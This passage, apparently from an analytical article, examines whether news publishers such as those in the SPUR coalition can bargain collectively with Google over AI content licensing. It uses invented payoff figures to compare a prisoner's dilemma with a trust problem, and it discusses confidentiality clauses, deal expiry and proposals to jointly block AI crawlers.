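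That reason fits a slightly different problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that two publishers would earn $12 million each if both held out for a better price, and $5 million each if both signed now. A publisher that held out alone would get nothing. The remaining question is how much Google would pay a publisher that signed alone:

- **At $15 million**, signing is always the better choice, and the publishers face a true prisoner's dilemma.
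- **At $8 million**, each would rather hold out, but only if it trusts the other to do the same.

In the first case, only a binding agreement would keep the publishers together, and such an agreement is risky under American antitrust law. In the second case, a coalition could help just by giving each publisher confidence in the others. The source's remark about competitors suggests the second case, because a suspect in a true prisoner's dilemma would talk even if the other stayed silent.

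SPUR's members have given one another little reason for that confidence. *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times*, which helped found the coalition, have also signed with Google. AP, which sits on its board, supplies Gemini with news, and *The New York Times* sells its work to Amazon.

Madhav Chinnappa, who helped manage Google's partnerships with publishers for 13 years, told Ponsford that individual and collective deals are "not mutually exclusive". That is true of setting standards, because a publisher can sell to Google today and still help write better terms for its next contract. It is less true of bargaining over price, because the confidentiality clauses Ponsford describes stop a group's members from comparing offers, and a publisher that has promised not to sue can't join a lawsuit. Google also has less reason to pay a group for stories it has already licensed from the group's biggest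 members.

Chinnappa thinks the current deals are bad for the industry in the long run. He wants publishers to jointly block AI crawlers and sell access through a shared data service, which would also record how often AI companies use each publisher's work. Such a service would have little to offer Google as long as large publishers keep supplying Google separately.

A commentary from Brookings, an American think tank, argues that publishers have more power than they tend to use, because AI systems get worse without a steady supply of good human work. The argument is convincing for news publishers as a whole, but much less so for a single network.

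Publishers may get another chance to act together when the current contracts expire. The British deals reportedly last two years, and one publisher told Ponsford it could leave with 90 days' notice. Another of his sources fears Google could dominate consumer AI by then and no longer need to pay anyone. CNN could join a collective negotiation over Google's use of its work only if its contract had ended or allowed it to leave early.
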